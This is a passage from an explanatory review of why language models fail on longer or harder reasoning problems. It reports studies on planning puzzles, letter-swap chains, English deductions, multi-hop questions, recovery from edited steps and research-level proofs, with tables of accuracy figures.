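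Results from 2026 show that such limits move quickly. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at Blocks World by working out which blocks had to come off each stack and dealing with them in order. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in the Apple study cut their reasoning short on hard puzzles. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, still reports failures as the puzzles become more complex.

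*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tests leading models on hard sudoku, mazes and a sudoku variant called Snowflake. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles of each kind. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually within a few thousand tokens. The April Snowflake puzzles came from an earlier generator, so the two results aren't directly comparable. On the mazes, the newer models' most common mistake was finding a path that reached the goal but wasn't the shortest, which happened in 14 to 21 of 50 mazes. This mistake doesn't show that any single step was wrong or unfamiliar.

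### Training on the model's own attempts

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Unlike correct worked solutions, these attempts can include wrong totals, dead ends and fresh starts, so the model learns to recover from mistakes. It also practices with longer histories. If it tries three approaches to a five-step problem, its last steps follow far more text than a five-step worked solution contains.

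This mostly reduces shift from the model's own errors and does less about shift from the task. Suppose all the training problems involve multiplying five-digit numbers, so that no correct solution contains a column total of 700. The model might reach that total by mistake, but if it continues from there, even flawlessly, the answer will usually be wrong and earn no reward. Training instead rewards going back and correcting the total. The model therefore gets little useful practice at handling totals that large, which it would need to do for ten-digit numbers.

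Gains also stop when the problems are too hard. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. With 95 percent accuracy per step and independent errors, a model solves a 20-step problem 36 percent of the time, so at least one of 16 attempts will almost certainly succeed. It solves a 100-step problem only 0.6 percent of the time, so all 16 attempts fail about nine times out of ten.

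One solution is to lengthen the problems gradually, for example by chaining short problems so that the answer to one becomes the input to the next. If practice on 20-step problems raises accuracy to 99 percent per step, the model will complete 37 percent of the 100-step problems and can learn from those. This fails if the longer problems contain a new kind of step that the model always gets wrong.

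The Apple experiments are only indirect evidence on this point. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on larger puzzles, but they also wrote more before answering, and their training wasn't restricted to small puzzles. A cleaner test would apply reinforcement learning only on short problems, then measure accuracy on correct prefixes of longer ones. If the gains came only from better recovery from errors, accuracy on those prefixes would hardly change.

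### Swapping letters between boxes

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which longer problems introduce no new kinds of state. The letters A to D start in four boxes, and the model follows a list of swaps, writing out the contents of all four boxes after each one. The prompt contains three worked examples, with two, three and four swaps, and the test problems have up to 24. The 24 possible arrangements and six possible swaps make 144 combinations. The examples show at most nine of these, so a model that succeeds must already know, or quickly work out, what a swap does.

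Xin also tested whether models rely on what they have written, by replacing one written arrangement in each problem with a different valid one and letting the model continue. A model follows the edit if it applies the remaining swaps correctly to the new arrangement. The table shows results for some of the 25 models. Guessing would give the right answer 4.2 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct on 24 swaps, with steps | Correct on 4 or more swaps, answer only | Follows the edit |
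|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.7% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0% | 4.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 3.9% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0% | 3.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.3% | 5.0% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 3.7% | 72.5% |

Qwen3-14B failed on one of the 300 problems with 24 swaps, although the longest example had only four. Without written steps, no model did noticeably better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. The largest models can therefore extend short chains to much longer ones if each step is small and the written state contains all the information needed for the next step.

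Unfamiliar arrangements don't explain the smaller models' failures, since every arrangement can also occur in short problems. A constant error rate doesn't explain all of the failures either. With a constant rate, Gemma 3 4B's 30 percent accuracy on 24 swaps would correspond to about 95 percent accuracy per step. If the edits were spread evenly over the steps, about 78 percent of its unedited chains would then have been correct up to the place of the edit, but 94 percent were. Its steps probably became less reliable late in the chain or when the list of swaps was long, as with the long rows in the parity task.

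When an edit introduces a mistake that leads to an ordinary state, large models carry on correctly from the wrong arrangement and reach the wrong answer. No model returned to the true sequence more than 6 percent of the time. To do so, it would have had to ignore the written state and redo all the swaps from the start. Xin contrasts this with slips in mathematical solutions, which often contradict something in the problem and are easier to correct.

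A single valid edit therefore does little damage to later steps, at least in the larger models. With self-conditioning, by contrast, accuracy drops as wrong answers build up in the history. Xin made only one edit per problem, so the results don't show how a model would respond to repeated errors. Extended reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, but Xin switched it off in Qwen3, so the results also don't show whether more reasoning would lead the model to check earlier edits.

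## Do deductions and multi-hop questions in plain language fail the same way?

Models also do worse on plain-language problems that take more steps, but few of the measured failures resemble the oversized column totals of long multiplication. In English deductions, models often fail by taking a valid step that doesn't help reach the conclusion. On questions that chain several facts together, their accuracy drops most when they have to combine the facts without writing out any steps. The clearest signs of unfamiliar states come from small models trained from scratch, and they concern computation inside the network rather than written steps.

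### One planning problem in three formats

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested directly whether a procedure learned from symbols carries over to prose. Each problem lists the steps of an everyday task, how long each one takes and which must come before which. The model has to find the shortest time in which the whole task can be done if any number of steps can happen at once. To mow a lawn, for example, someone gets out the mower (5 minutes), checks its fuel (5) and its parts (15), starts it (5) and mows (60). The two checks can overlap, so the answer is the total time for the slowest chain of dependent steps, 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

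The team wrote these problems in three formats. The prose version reads much like the one above. The graph version has one table showing which numbered steps lead to which and another listing durations, and the model has to find the longest path. The code version has a Python function that finds the longest path, and its input, and the model has to give the output. The same procedure solves all three. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one format, then tested them in every format. They used four training methods, including reinforcement learning, and repeated the experiment with Llama and Olmo models.

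Training greatly improved performance on problems in the same format, but training on graphs or code improved performance on prose only a little, if at all, and sometimes made it worse. Larger models transferred no better. When a model trained on graphs read a prose problem, it added up all the durations, which for the lawn would give 90 minutes. It had failed to recognise the problem as one about paths, so it didn't use what it had learned about working through a graph. This failure happens at the start of the chain, so it would affect short problems as much as long ones.

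Training on graphs first helped the model solve prose problems, provided it then trained on prose. After 40 rounds of reinforcement learning on graphs and 40 on prose, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 78.2 percent of the prose problems, compared with 69.8 percent after 80 rounds on prose alone. In the reverse order, it solved only 43.1 percent. Starting with symbolic problems doesn't always help, though. A model that trained first on code, which it learned poorly, reached 38.2 percent after 40 rounds on prose, compared with 53.8 percent for a model with the same prose training and no code.

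Wording alone also lowered accuracy. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the prose problems in African American Vernacular English without changing the plans, their best model's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 57.3 percent. This counts as a distribution shift because the new wording affected whether the model got its steps right, but making a problem longer without changing its dialect wouldn't cause it.

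In an appendix experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models on small plans and tested them on larger ones in the same format. Every method except training on answers alone improved accuracy on the larger plans. They conclude that current models generalize more easily from easy to hard problems within a format than from one format to another. Accuracy still fell as the plans grew, but they measured only final answers, so this doesn't show that single steps became less reliable.

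In the same study, the accuracy of models trained on prose had a correlation of 0.24 with a problem's structural similarity to a close match in the training data, and 0.18 with the number of fairly similar training problems. This fits the idea that familiarity matters, but the correlations are weak and concern whole problems. Problems with simple plans may also be both easier to solve and easier to match.

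Models could fail in the same way in both formats even if a procedure learned in one doesn't carry over to the other. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, asked widely used reasoning models to write proofs about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and how they relate. Logical complexity affected the results more than whether the input was in formal notation or English. These models had much broader training than the ones Lin and colleagues fine-tuned, and had presumably seen plenty of both formats.

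Fine-tuned models don't always decline in the same way, though. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), accuracy fell gradually with depth when the problems were in natural language. In a version without natural language, two of the models had already dropped to chance accuracy at depths of 3 and 4. Their training left out depths 8 to 11, so they failed well within the range they had been trained on.

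### Valid steps that lead nowhere

PrOntoQA is a computer-generated test in which English deductions can be checked line by line. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) built its problems from short statements about categories. In one problem, Fae is a cat, each cat is a carnivore, carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model must decide whether Fae is herbivorous. Every step infers that something is a G because it is an F and all Fs are Gs. Some versions use invented words such as "wumpus", so that the model can't rely on facts about animals from its training.

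Saparov and He gave OpenAI's InstructGPT eight worked examples followed by a new problem. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2 percent of its steps were valid and 5.9 percent were invalid. But when the statements were given in the reverse order of the proof, its accuracy on these problems was no better than chance. In failed proofs, the model usually first left the correct solution by taking a valid step that didn't help. The longer it continued in the wrong direction, the less likely it was to return to the correct solution.

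Per-step accuracy therefore depends on what counts as a correct step. InstructGPT rarely broke the rules of logic, but it often chose badly when several valid steps were available, a choice that doesn't arise in column addition.

Several details count against unfamiliar states as the main cause. The worked examples in the prompt had as many steps as the test problem, even for five-step proofs. The model did slightly worse on false statements made of ordinary words, such as "All mammals are cats", than on statements with invented words, so unfamiliar words weren't the main difficulty either. It did much better with true statements, and its accuracy on them didn't drop between three and five steps. Saparov and He think the model used its knowledge of the world to skip steps.

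The model may have seldom recovered from an unhelpful step because it lacked practice with states that a correct solution wouldn't reach. But Saparov and He found the same general pattern when the examples in the prompt showed a search that took wrong paths and backed out of them. A few examples may be too little practice, but the result suggests that not having seen a recovery was only part of the model's difficulty.

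Later models also have trouble planning proofs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tests this in English while varying the lookahead, which is how far ahead a solver must search to tell which branch leads to the goal. With two or four branches, accuracy seemed to stay above zero even at long lookaheads, which the paper attributes to guessing. Choosing a branch can look like one small step but require searching much of the remaining proof. Such a choice is more like the oversized steps of direct multiplication than an unfamiliar column total.

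### Longer proofs, new rules and new combinations

A proof can be hard because it has many steps, because it uses a rule the model hasn't practised, or because it combines familiar rules in a new way. The original PrOntoQA uses only one rule, so it can't separate these causes. Its successor, PrOntoQA-OOD (Saparov et al., 2023), covers six rules and proofs that combine them. OOD stands for "out of demonstration", because the test problems can differ from the examples in the prompt.

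Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, used this dataset to test 23 small open models. The models had particular difficulty with proof by cases, which shows that a conclusion follows whichever of several possibilities is true, and proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of a claim and derives something impossible. Even with worked examples in the prompt, models became capable of proof by cases only between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and of proof by contradiction at about 1.6 billion.

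Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned six of the smallest models on 300 examples of each rule. They report much better results on the four simpler rules, even without examples in the prompt, but not on proof by cases or by contradiction. Since every rule had the same number of fine-tuning examples, the remaining difference probably has more to do with how hard the rules are. Both of these harder rules require longer chains, and the solver has to keep track of an assumption that may turn out to be false. They may also have been rarer in the models' original training data, and 300 examples might not make up for that.

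New combinations of familiar rules should cause less trouble because the model has practised each kind of step. However, the earlier tests on Greek letters and letter transformations provide evidence both for and against this.

The standard tests are too short to be of much use for studying longer English proofs with current models, since most stop at about five steps. PrOntoQA's generator can't go further because it has only 17 concept names, so *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses newly generated problems, up to a depth of 64.

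*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) also tests longer chains, but in the logic programming language Prolog, to avoid ambiguity and interference from background knowledge. Even so, models failed on proofs more than ten steps deep. Each proof is a single chain of steps, so poor choices between branches are a less likely cause than in PrOntoQA. Each step also resembles the last, which makes unfamiliar intermediate results an unlikely cause. Accumulating errors or longer prompts could explain the failures, but we can't infer from either how the same models would do in prose.

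In training experiments, performance depended on more than the number of steps. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes models that were trained to judge whether logical statements were true, using statements with short proofs, and then tested on statements with longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well when the problems were varied and fairly shallow. On narrow sets of problems with deep proofs, they did worse than models that answered directly. The paper's theory suggests that they did poorly on deep proofs because long written chains expose weaknesses in handling long context. More variety would help if the difficulty were instead unfamiliar states, because the model would see more of them in training.

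In *Certify What You Plant* (2026), models trained only on problems whose proofs need one to three steps did much better than models trained only on problems that need eight or more. If seeing enough states were all that mattered, the long proofs should have been the better preparation, because they pass through more intermediate conclusions. The short problems also contained more irrelevant statements, which helped, but removing these lowered the score on one test only from 0.62 to 0.54, still well above the score after training on long proofs. In all three model families, mixing in some short problems was enough to prevent the collapse seen with long proofs alone. Short proofs may make a rule easier to learn because fewer steps separate the premises from the answer.

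### Questions that chain several facts

A multi-hop question requires several facts, and each hop leads from one fact to the next. The intermediate state is usually a name. To find the country of the person who wrote the play *Candida*, a model must first identify Bernard Shaw. More hops need not lead to less familiar states, because a fourth hop may end at Ireland or Paris as easily as a first. In column multiplication, by contrast, longer numbers always make larger totals possible.

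A chain of facts can still lead to an obscure subject, as Ruth's family tree leads from her mother to a woman who appears in only one parish register. A model may then fail because it has never learned the next fact. Writing more steps won't supply that fact, though a document in the prompt could. To test whether rarity makes the step itself less reliable, an experimenter would have to put all the facts in the prompt and compare well-known names with rare ones at the same hop.

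*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy at each hop. Its 967 test questions each have four hops, and human experts checked the answer to every question. One question asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933. Models choose each answer from four options.

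The team asked about each hop separately and supplied the correct answers to the earlier hops, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The table shows the share of wrong answers when models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Answer | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 14.4% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | With reasoning | 6.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
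| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct | 9.4% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With reasoning | 6.4% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Direct | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | With reasoning | 5.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The error rate barely changes over the first three hops, then jumps on the last one, even though everything before it is correct. One would expect this pattern from shift caused by the task, but a simpler explanation is that the last hop is harder. Every question contains some mathematics, and the last hop often has to combine two earlier results. In the example, the model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and also know when Irish parties were founded, which is harder than naming the author of a play.

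The team's choice of questions may have made the last hop even harder. They discarded machine-written questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly. The answer to the whole question is the answer to its last hop, so this filter tends to remove questions with an easy last hop. Gu and colleagues don't make clear whether they also filtered the test questions. Asking the same kind of sub-question at different points in the chain would show whether its position matters.

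Mistakes in earlier hops added less to the error rate. When models worked from their own earlier answers without written reasoning, their average error rate at the last hop was 33.0 percent, 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct earlier answers. Unfamiliar states can't account for all of that increase, because some of it must come from models reasoning correctly about the wrong person or country.

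With written reasoning, errors on single hops seem to account for the errors on whole questions, with little added by difficulty in linking the hops. Multiplying GPT-5.4's four single-hop accuracies gives 66 percent, and it answered 71 percent of the full questions correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures are 67 and 73 percent, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 65 and 73 percent. The multiplication is not from Gu and colleagues, and it assumes independent errors. Models can do better than the product because they can sometimes pick the right final option after a wrong intermediate answer.

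Without written reasoning, models had trouble linking hops they could answer separately. Even when they had answered all four hops correctly one by one, they got the whole question right only about 60 percent of the time. Writing out the steps raised their accuracy on these questions by 21.9 percentage points. The benefit shrank as models got more of the single hops wrong, and disappeared when they got three wrong.

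Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, compared questions with different numbers of hops. They replaced the intermediate people and places in existing questions with invented ones and supplied documents rewritten to include the new facts. GPT-4o's answers were exactly right for 43.8 percent of two-hop questions, 36.7 percent of three-hop questions and 31.9 percent of four-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9, 45.1 and 40.7 percent.

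Longer questions in CRiT-QA also contain more distractions. A two-hop question has two false trails and a four-hop question has four. Each trail leaves the correct path at a different hop and has its own supporting text. Yun and colleagues designed it this way to make longer questions harder, but the scores therefore can't separate the effect of extra hops from that of extra misleading text.

Across questions of all lengths together, switching from real to invented facts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.2 points, and adding the false trails lowered it by another 3.1. Invented facts bring in unfamiliar names and also stop the model from filling gaps from memory, so either or both could explain the larger loss. PrOntoQA's false statements separate these two effects better, because they use familiar words but the model's memory doesn't help with them.

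### Combining facts without written steps

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in 15 open models and required them to answer immediately. Their tests therefore measure how many facts a model can combine internally before it writes anything. A model that fails three-hop questions under these conditions may have no trouble with them when it can write out its steps.

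One test uses questions that require a chain of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The table shows how often three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered correctly. Prompts that included the facts used invented names and also contained 16 false chains. When the prompt left the facts out, the team tested each model only on chains for which it knew each individual fact.

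| Source of the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt, up to 3 hops | 94% or more |
| Prompt, 6 hops | 4–29% |
| Memory, 2 hops | 37–64% |
| Memory, 4 or more hops | 12% or less |

Rare names and missing knowledge can't easily explain the decline, because Detkov and colleagues used only popular people, places and works and checked each fact separately. A second test requires no real-world knowledge. The prompt lists the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points with two-letter names, and the model has to name a point exactly two links away from a given one. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. They often failed to make a second hop within one hidden computation, even when the prompt contained all the information they needed.

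Training data also affects which facts a model can combine in this way. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text included two-hop facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for some of these people and only single facts for the rest.

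The models could learn single facts with up to 97 percent accuracy, both about people who had appeared in two-hop facts and about people who had not. On two-hop questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, accuracy reached 76 percent for the first group with the best mixture of training text. For the second group, it never rose above about 2 percent with any of the nine kinds of extra text. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at that level for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models learn to combine facts about particular people but don't learn to combine facts in general.

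Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason in an eight-layer network trained on symbols. However long training continued, the network could answer a new two-hop question only if the second fact had already appeared as a second hop in training. This is because the lower layers find the answer when the question involves a single fact, and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate name, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact from there. They were not trained to do this with facts that appeared only on their own.

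This is a case of an unfamiliar state, though it occurs inside the network. Zhang and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on the missing states. They trained the upper layers to look up those single facts from internal representations, without showing them any two-hop questions, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. Another remedy was to run the same layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. The network could then answer all the types of two-hop question.

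Writing down the intermediate name should work much like running the layers twice. The name re-enters the network at the first layer, so the second hop becomes a question about a single fact. If that is right, the failures in these two studies are weak evidence about written chains, except where a model skips a step and tries to do two hops at once.

### After a wrong step

In long multiplication, one wrong digit usually ruins the answer because later steps use it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether mistakes have the same effect in other kinds of reasoning. They took chains that had led to the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A model can bypass the mistake by continuing as if it weren't there, correct it openly (for instance, by writing that the problem says 3, not 7), or follow it to a wrong answer.

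For Gemma-2-9B, the averages over three sets of questions were 45.3 percent bypassed, 26.9 percent corrected and 27.8 percent propagated to a wrong answer. The split between bypassed and corrected is uncertain because a language model sorted the cases, and the share of recovered answers it labeled as bypasses ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent depending on its instructions. Human readers agreed most with the labels it gave under the instructions that led to the most bypasses. The share of wrong answers doesn't depend on those instructions. The next table gives that share for each model on GSM8K's word problems, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

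| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Some of the BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high. In a small sample of Gemma's answers marked wrong on that benchmark, human readers judged 40 percent to be bypasses that the scoring had missed because the answers were words or letters.

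Arithmetic appears at both extremes. When Jia and Mu changed a number in Gemma's solutions, the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9 percent of the time on GSM8K problems but 64.5 percent of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The size of the change made little difference. Apparently, the model can recover the right value from the question in an easy word problem but depends on what it has written in a long calculation. A wrong digit is therefore most damaging when the model can't easily do without the written steps, which could happen in prose as well as in arithmetic.

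Jia and Mu attribute almost all the variation they can explain to the difficulty of the task. But they give multistep arithmetic its own difficulty level, above all the other tasks, so some of the effect they attribute to difficulty may come from the kind of task. In the same arithmetic problems, a false statement in words led to a wrong answer only 18.6 percent of the time. Changed numbers also did much less harm in counting objects (16.2 percent) and evaluating true-or-false expressions (18.9 percent) than in arithmetic. Whether the next step uses the altered value evidently matters too.

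DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a reasoning model, followed mistakes much less often than the other two on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that this kind of training makes a model more likely to check its work. That would fit the running-sum experiment, where wrong answers in the history no longer affected models that reasoned at length.

The bypasses complicate any study of written states. If a model can ignore a wrong line, its next step depends partly on the original question or on calculations it hasn't written down, so a strange line in the chain may do no harm. A wrong final answer also doesn't show that later steps became less reliable. Testing that would require checking whether each later step is correct given the altered value, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum.

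## Do hard proofs contain unfamiliar steps?

Some hard proofs depend on a step unlike any in easier proofs, while others are hard only because they are long or because the right steps are hard to find. Only an unfamiliar step clearly resembles a column total larger than any in training in the toy arithmetic task. When AI models fail at research mathematics, they often make the error at the crux of the argument, but that step may be hard without being unfamiliar.

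### Length, search and new ideas

A problem can be hard because it has many steps, even if every step is routine. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes such a calculation from theoretical physics. Researchers knew in principle how to do it, but it seemed to require too much computation to be feasible. Anthropic's model Claude did it within about a month of von Hippel's challenge to AI companies. A long calculation can produce unfamiliar expressions if its expressions grow along the way, as the totals in column multiplication do, but many long calculations don't.

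A proof can also be hard because the solver has to search for the right sequence of steps, even if it has practised every one. If there are ten valid moves at every point, an eight-step proof is one of 100 million possible sequences. InstructGPT had this problem on a small scale in PrOntoQA, where it took valid steps that didn't help.

A proof may also need an object that no routine step produces. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has one such step:

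1. Take any finite list of primes. (Routine: to prove that a collection is infinite, show that every finite list leaves something out.)
2. Multiply the primes together, add 1 and call the result N. (The new idea.)
3. N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides it. (Routine: a standard fact about whole numbers.)
4. If q were on the list, it would divide both N and the product of the list, so it would also divide their difference, which is 1. (Routine: a basic property of division.)
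5. No prime divides 1, so q is missing from the list. (Routine.)

For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, multiplying the primes and adding 1 gives N = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Neither factor is on the list. A student who understands division can finish the proof once given N, but nothing in the theorem suggests constructing N this way.

The boundary between search and a new idea isn't sharp. One proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 takes any finite list of such primes, multiplies them together, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. Someone who knows Euclid's proof could find this expression by trying similar ones. The general theorem is that every sequence a, a + m, a + 2m and so on contains infinitely many primes if a and m have no common factor. Nobody knows a trick this simple that works for all such sequences, and Dirichlet's proof of 1837 used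 infinite series now called L-functions.

The comparison with multiplication is inexact. A column total of 700 is a new number to which the usual rule applies, whereas in Euclid's proof everything before step 2 is familiar but the step itself is new. In both cases, the easier problems used for training may include no example of the right move from a similar state.

Whether a step is unfamiliar to a model depends on the training data, not on how clever the step looks. Euclid's construction for proving that there are infinitely many primes has surely appeared many times in the training data of current models. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) even uses the infinity of primes to illustrate Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

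### Easy steps joined by rare hard ones

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying a relevant theorem, lead from one cluster to another, and the walk takes them with only a small probability, ε.

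Suppose there are K clusters of about M statements each, and a typical problem needs a number of hard steps proportional to K. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected number of steps to reach the goal is

KM/ε

The walk spends about 1/M of its time at any one statement in a cluster of M statements. Only a few statements have a hard step leading out, which the walk takes with probability of about ε when it is there. Leaving a cluster therefore takes around M/ε steps, and the walk has to leave about K clusters. With 10 clusters of 100 statements and an ε of one in 10,000, that comes to 10 million steps. The calculation assumes that the model never makes an invalid step, so more practice at making valid steps wouldn't shorten the walk.

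Making hard steps more likely would shorten the search for solutions. In Kim and colleagues' search method, the model explores a cluster with several walks in parallel, waits until they leave it, and records the exits as hard steps. Reinforcement learning then rewards those steps. If this makes them 50 times as likely, later solutions take about one fiftieth as long, and the whole search takes roughly as much computation as solving a single problem without it. Rewarding every unlikely step would be a mistake, because many of them stay inside the same cluster. Kim and colleagues also prove that, for a related task whose answer depends on the hard steps in a solution, a learner that sees only the surroundings of that solution cannot efficiently learn to distinguish hard steps from other unlikely ones.

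In this theory, hard steps are rare, but the model's initial training includes them because it draws steps from the whole graph. The amount of training needed to learn them all reliably grows with 1/ε². If the training problems had never left their clusters, nothing in training would have led the model to give the connecting steps any probability, and it wouldn't find them by searching among its own moves. This is an inference, since Kim and colleagues don't analyse training restricted to easy problems. It suggests that easy problems could be enough if each contained a single hard step and together they covered all the hard steps, but not if they contained only routine ones.

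The theory also leaves out mistakes. A walk can include millions of wasted steps but no false statements, whereas real models often produce false statements when they get stuck.

### Training on simpler mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn from easy problems. It controlled the training problems by generating them from 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on sets of about 1,000 problems, then tested on more complex problems of the same type, problems that combine two skills, or problems that look familiar but need a different method. All the problems ask for an answer rather than a proof.

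Training on the two lowest levels of complexity often helped at higher levels. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30 percent, then gained 61 points at the training levels and 53 points on more complex puzzles. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the training levels but only 8 beyond them.

Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is the closest of these tasks to toy arithmetic, because its levels depend on the size of the answer. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6 to 10 percent. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3 percent. Unfamiliar numbers could explain the low accuracy at level 5, but the model was already poor at level 3, so larger numbers may just have made the steps harder.

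Training helped less on the combined problems. The model often scored above 69 percent on the separate skills after training, but in most cases its accuracy on combinations rose by about 6 points or less. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combine common divisors with polynomial roots. In one example, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that has practised finding real roots will miss it if it compares the two polynomials' lists of real roots. Some of these problems therefore need a step that neither skill includes, and failing them doesn't show that the model can't recombine steps it knows.

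The problems that need a different method come closest to Euclid's step 2. In training, the model solves cubic equations by testing a short list of possible fractions. A test problem then asks for the solution of

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

None of the fractions solves the equation. The trick is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. The rest is school algebra. Setting u = t⁵ gives u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u can be 8, and x is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4.

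Reinforcement learning made the model better at the familiar method but rarely helped with these problems, and accuracy often stayed at 0 percent. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from simple cases where the familiar method still worked. On the unconventional version of problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of linearly independent rows), the model scored 70 percent before training and 30 points lower afterward. It must already have had a way of solving many of these problems, so unfamiliarity can't explain the loss. Training on the conventional problems apparently made the model less likely to use that approach, so in Kim and colleagues' terms, practice on easy problems can lower ε.

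Sun and colleagues also examined the errors that DeepSeek-R1, with no further training, made on matrix rank problems. They had another model label each line of its wrong solutions as a calculation, a guess about the answer, or something else. From level 1 to level 7, the share of text devoted to calculation fell from about 65 percent to below 40 percent, while guessing increased. The calculations DeepSeek-R1 wrote were more accurate at the higher levels.

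This is a rare measurement of individual steps in harder mathematics, and it doesn't fit the pattern from toy arithmetic. Larger matrices tend to produce more awkward intermediate numbers, so calculations should have become less accurate if unfamiliar numbers were the main problem. But the model chose which calculations to do and may have avoided the most awkward ones. The analysis also covers only solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

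Some errors did not come from reaching a hard state. At the lowest level, about 38 percent of wrong responses contained the right answer before the model replaced it with a wrong one.

### Errors at the crux

Studies of more advanced proofs often find that the problems are concentrated in a few places. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models explain routine steps at length and then pass over the difficult one with a phrase like "clearly, X holds". They also switch to another strategy when a step gets hard instead of working through it, and after several rounds they have tried many approaches without completing any.

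*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Failed proofs read fluently but go wrong in a few unjustified claims that the argument depends on. In an audit of eight failed proofs, every failure came from "premise smuggling", the use of an assumption not given in the problem.

These findings fit the idea that hard proofs consist of easy steps joined by rare hard ones, but they don't show that the hard steps were unfamiliar. A model might know the kind of argument a step requires and still fail because the argument is long, or because the claim is false and can't be proved. Abandoning a sound plan is also partly a failure of search.

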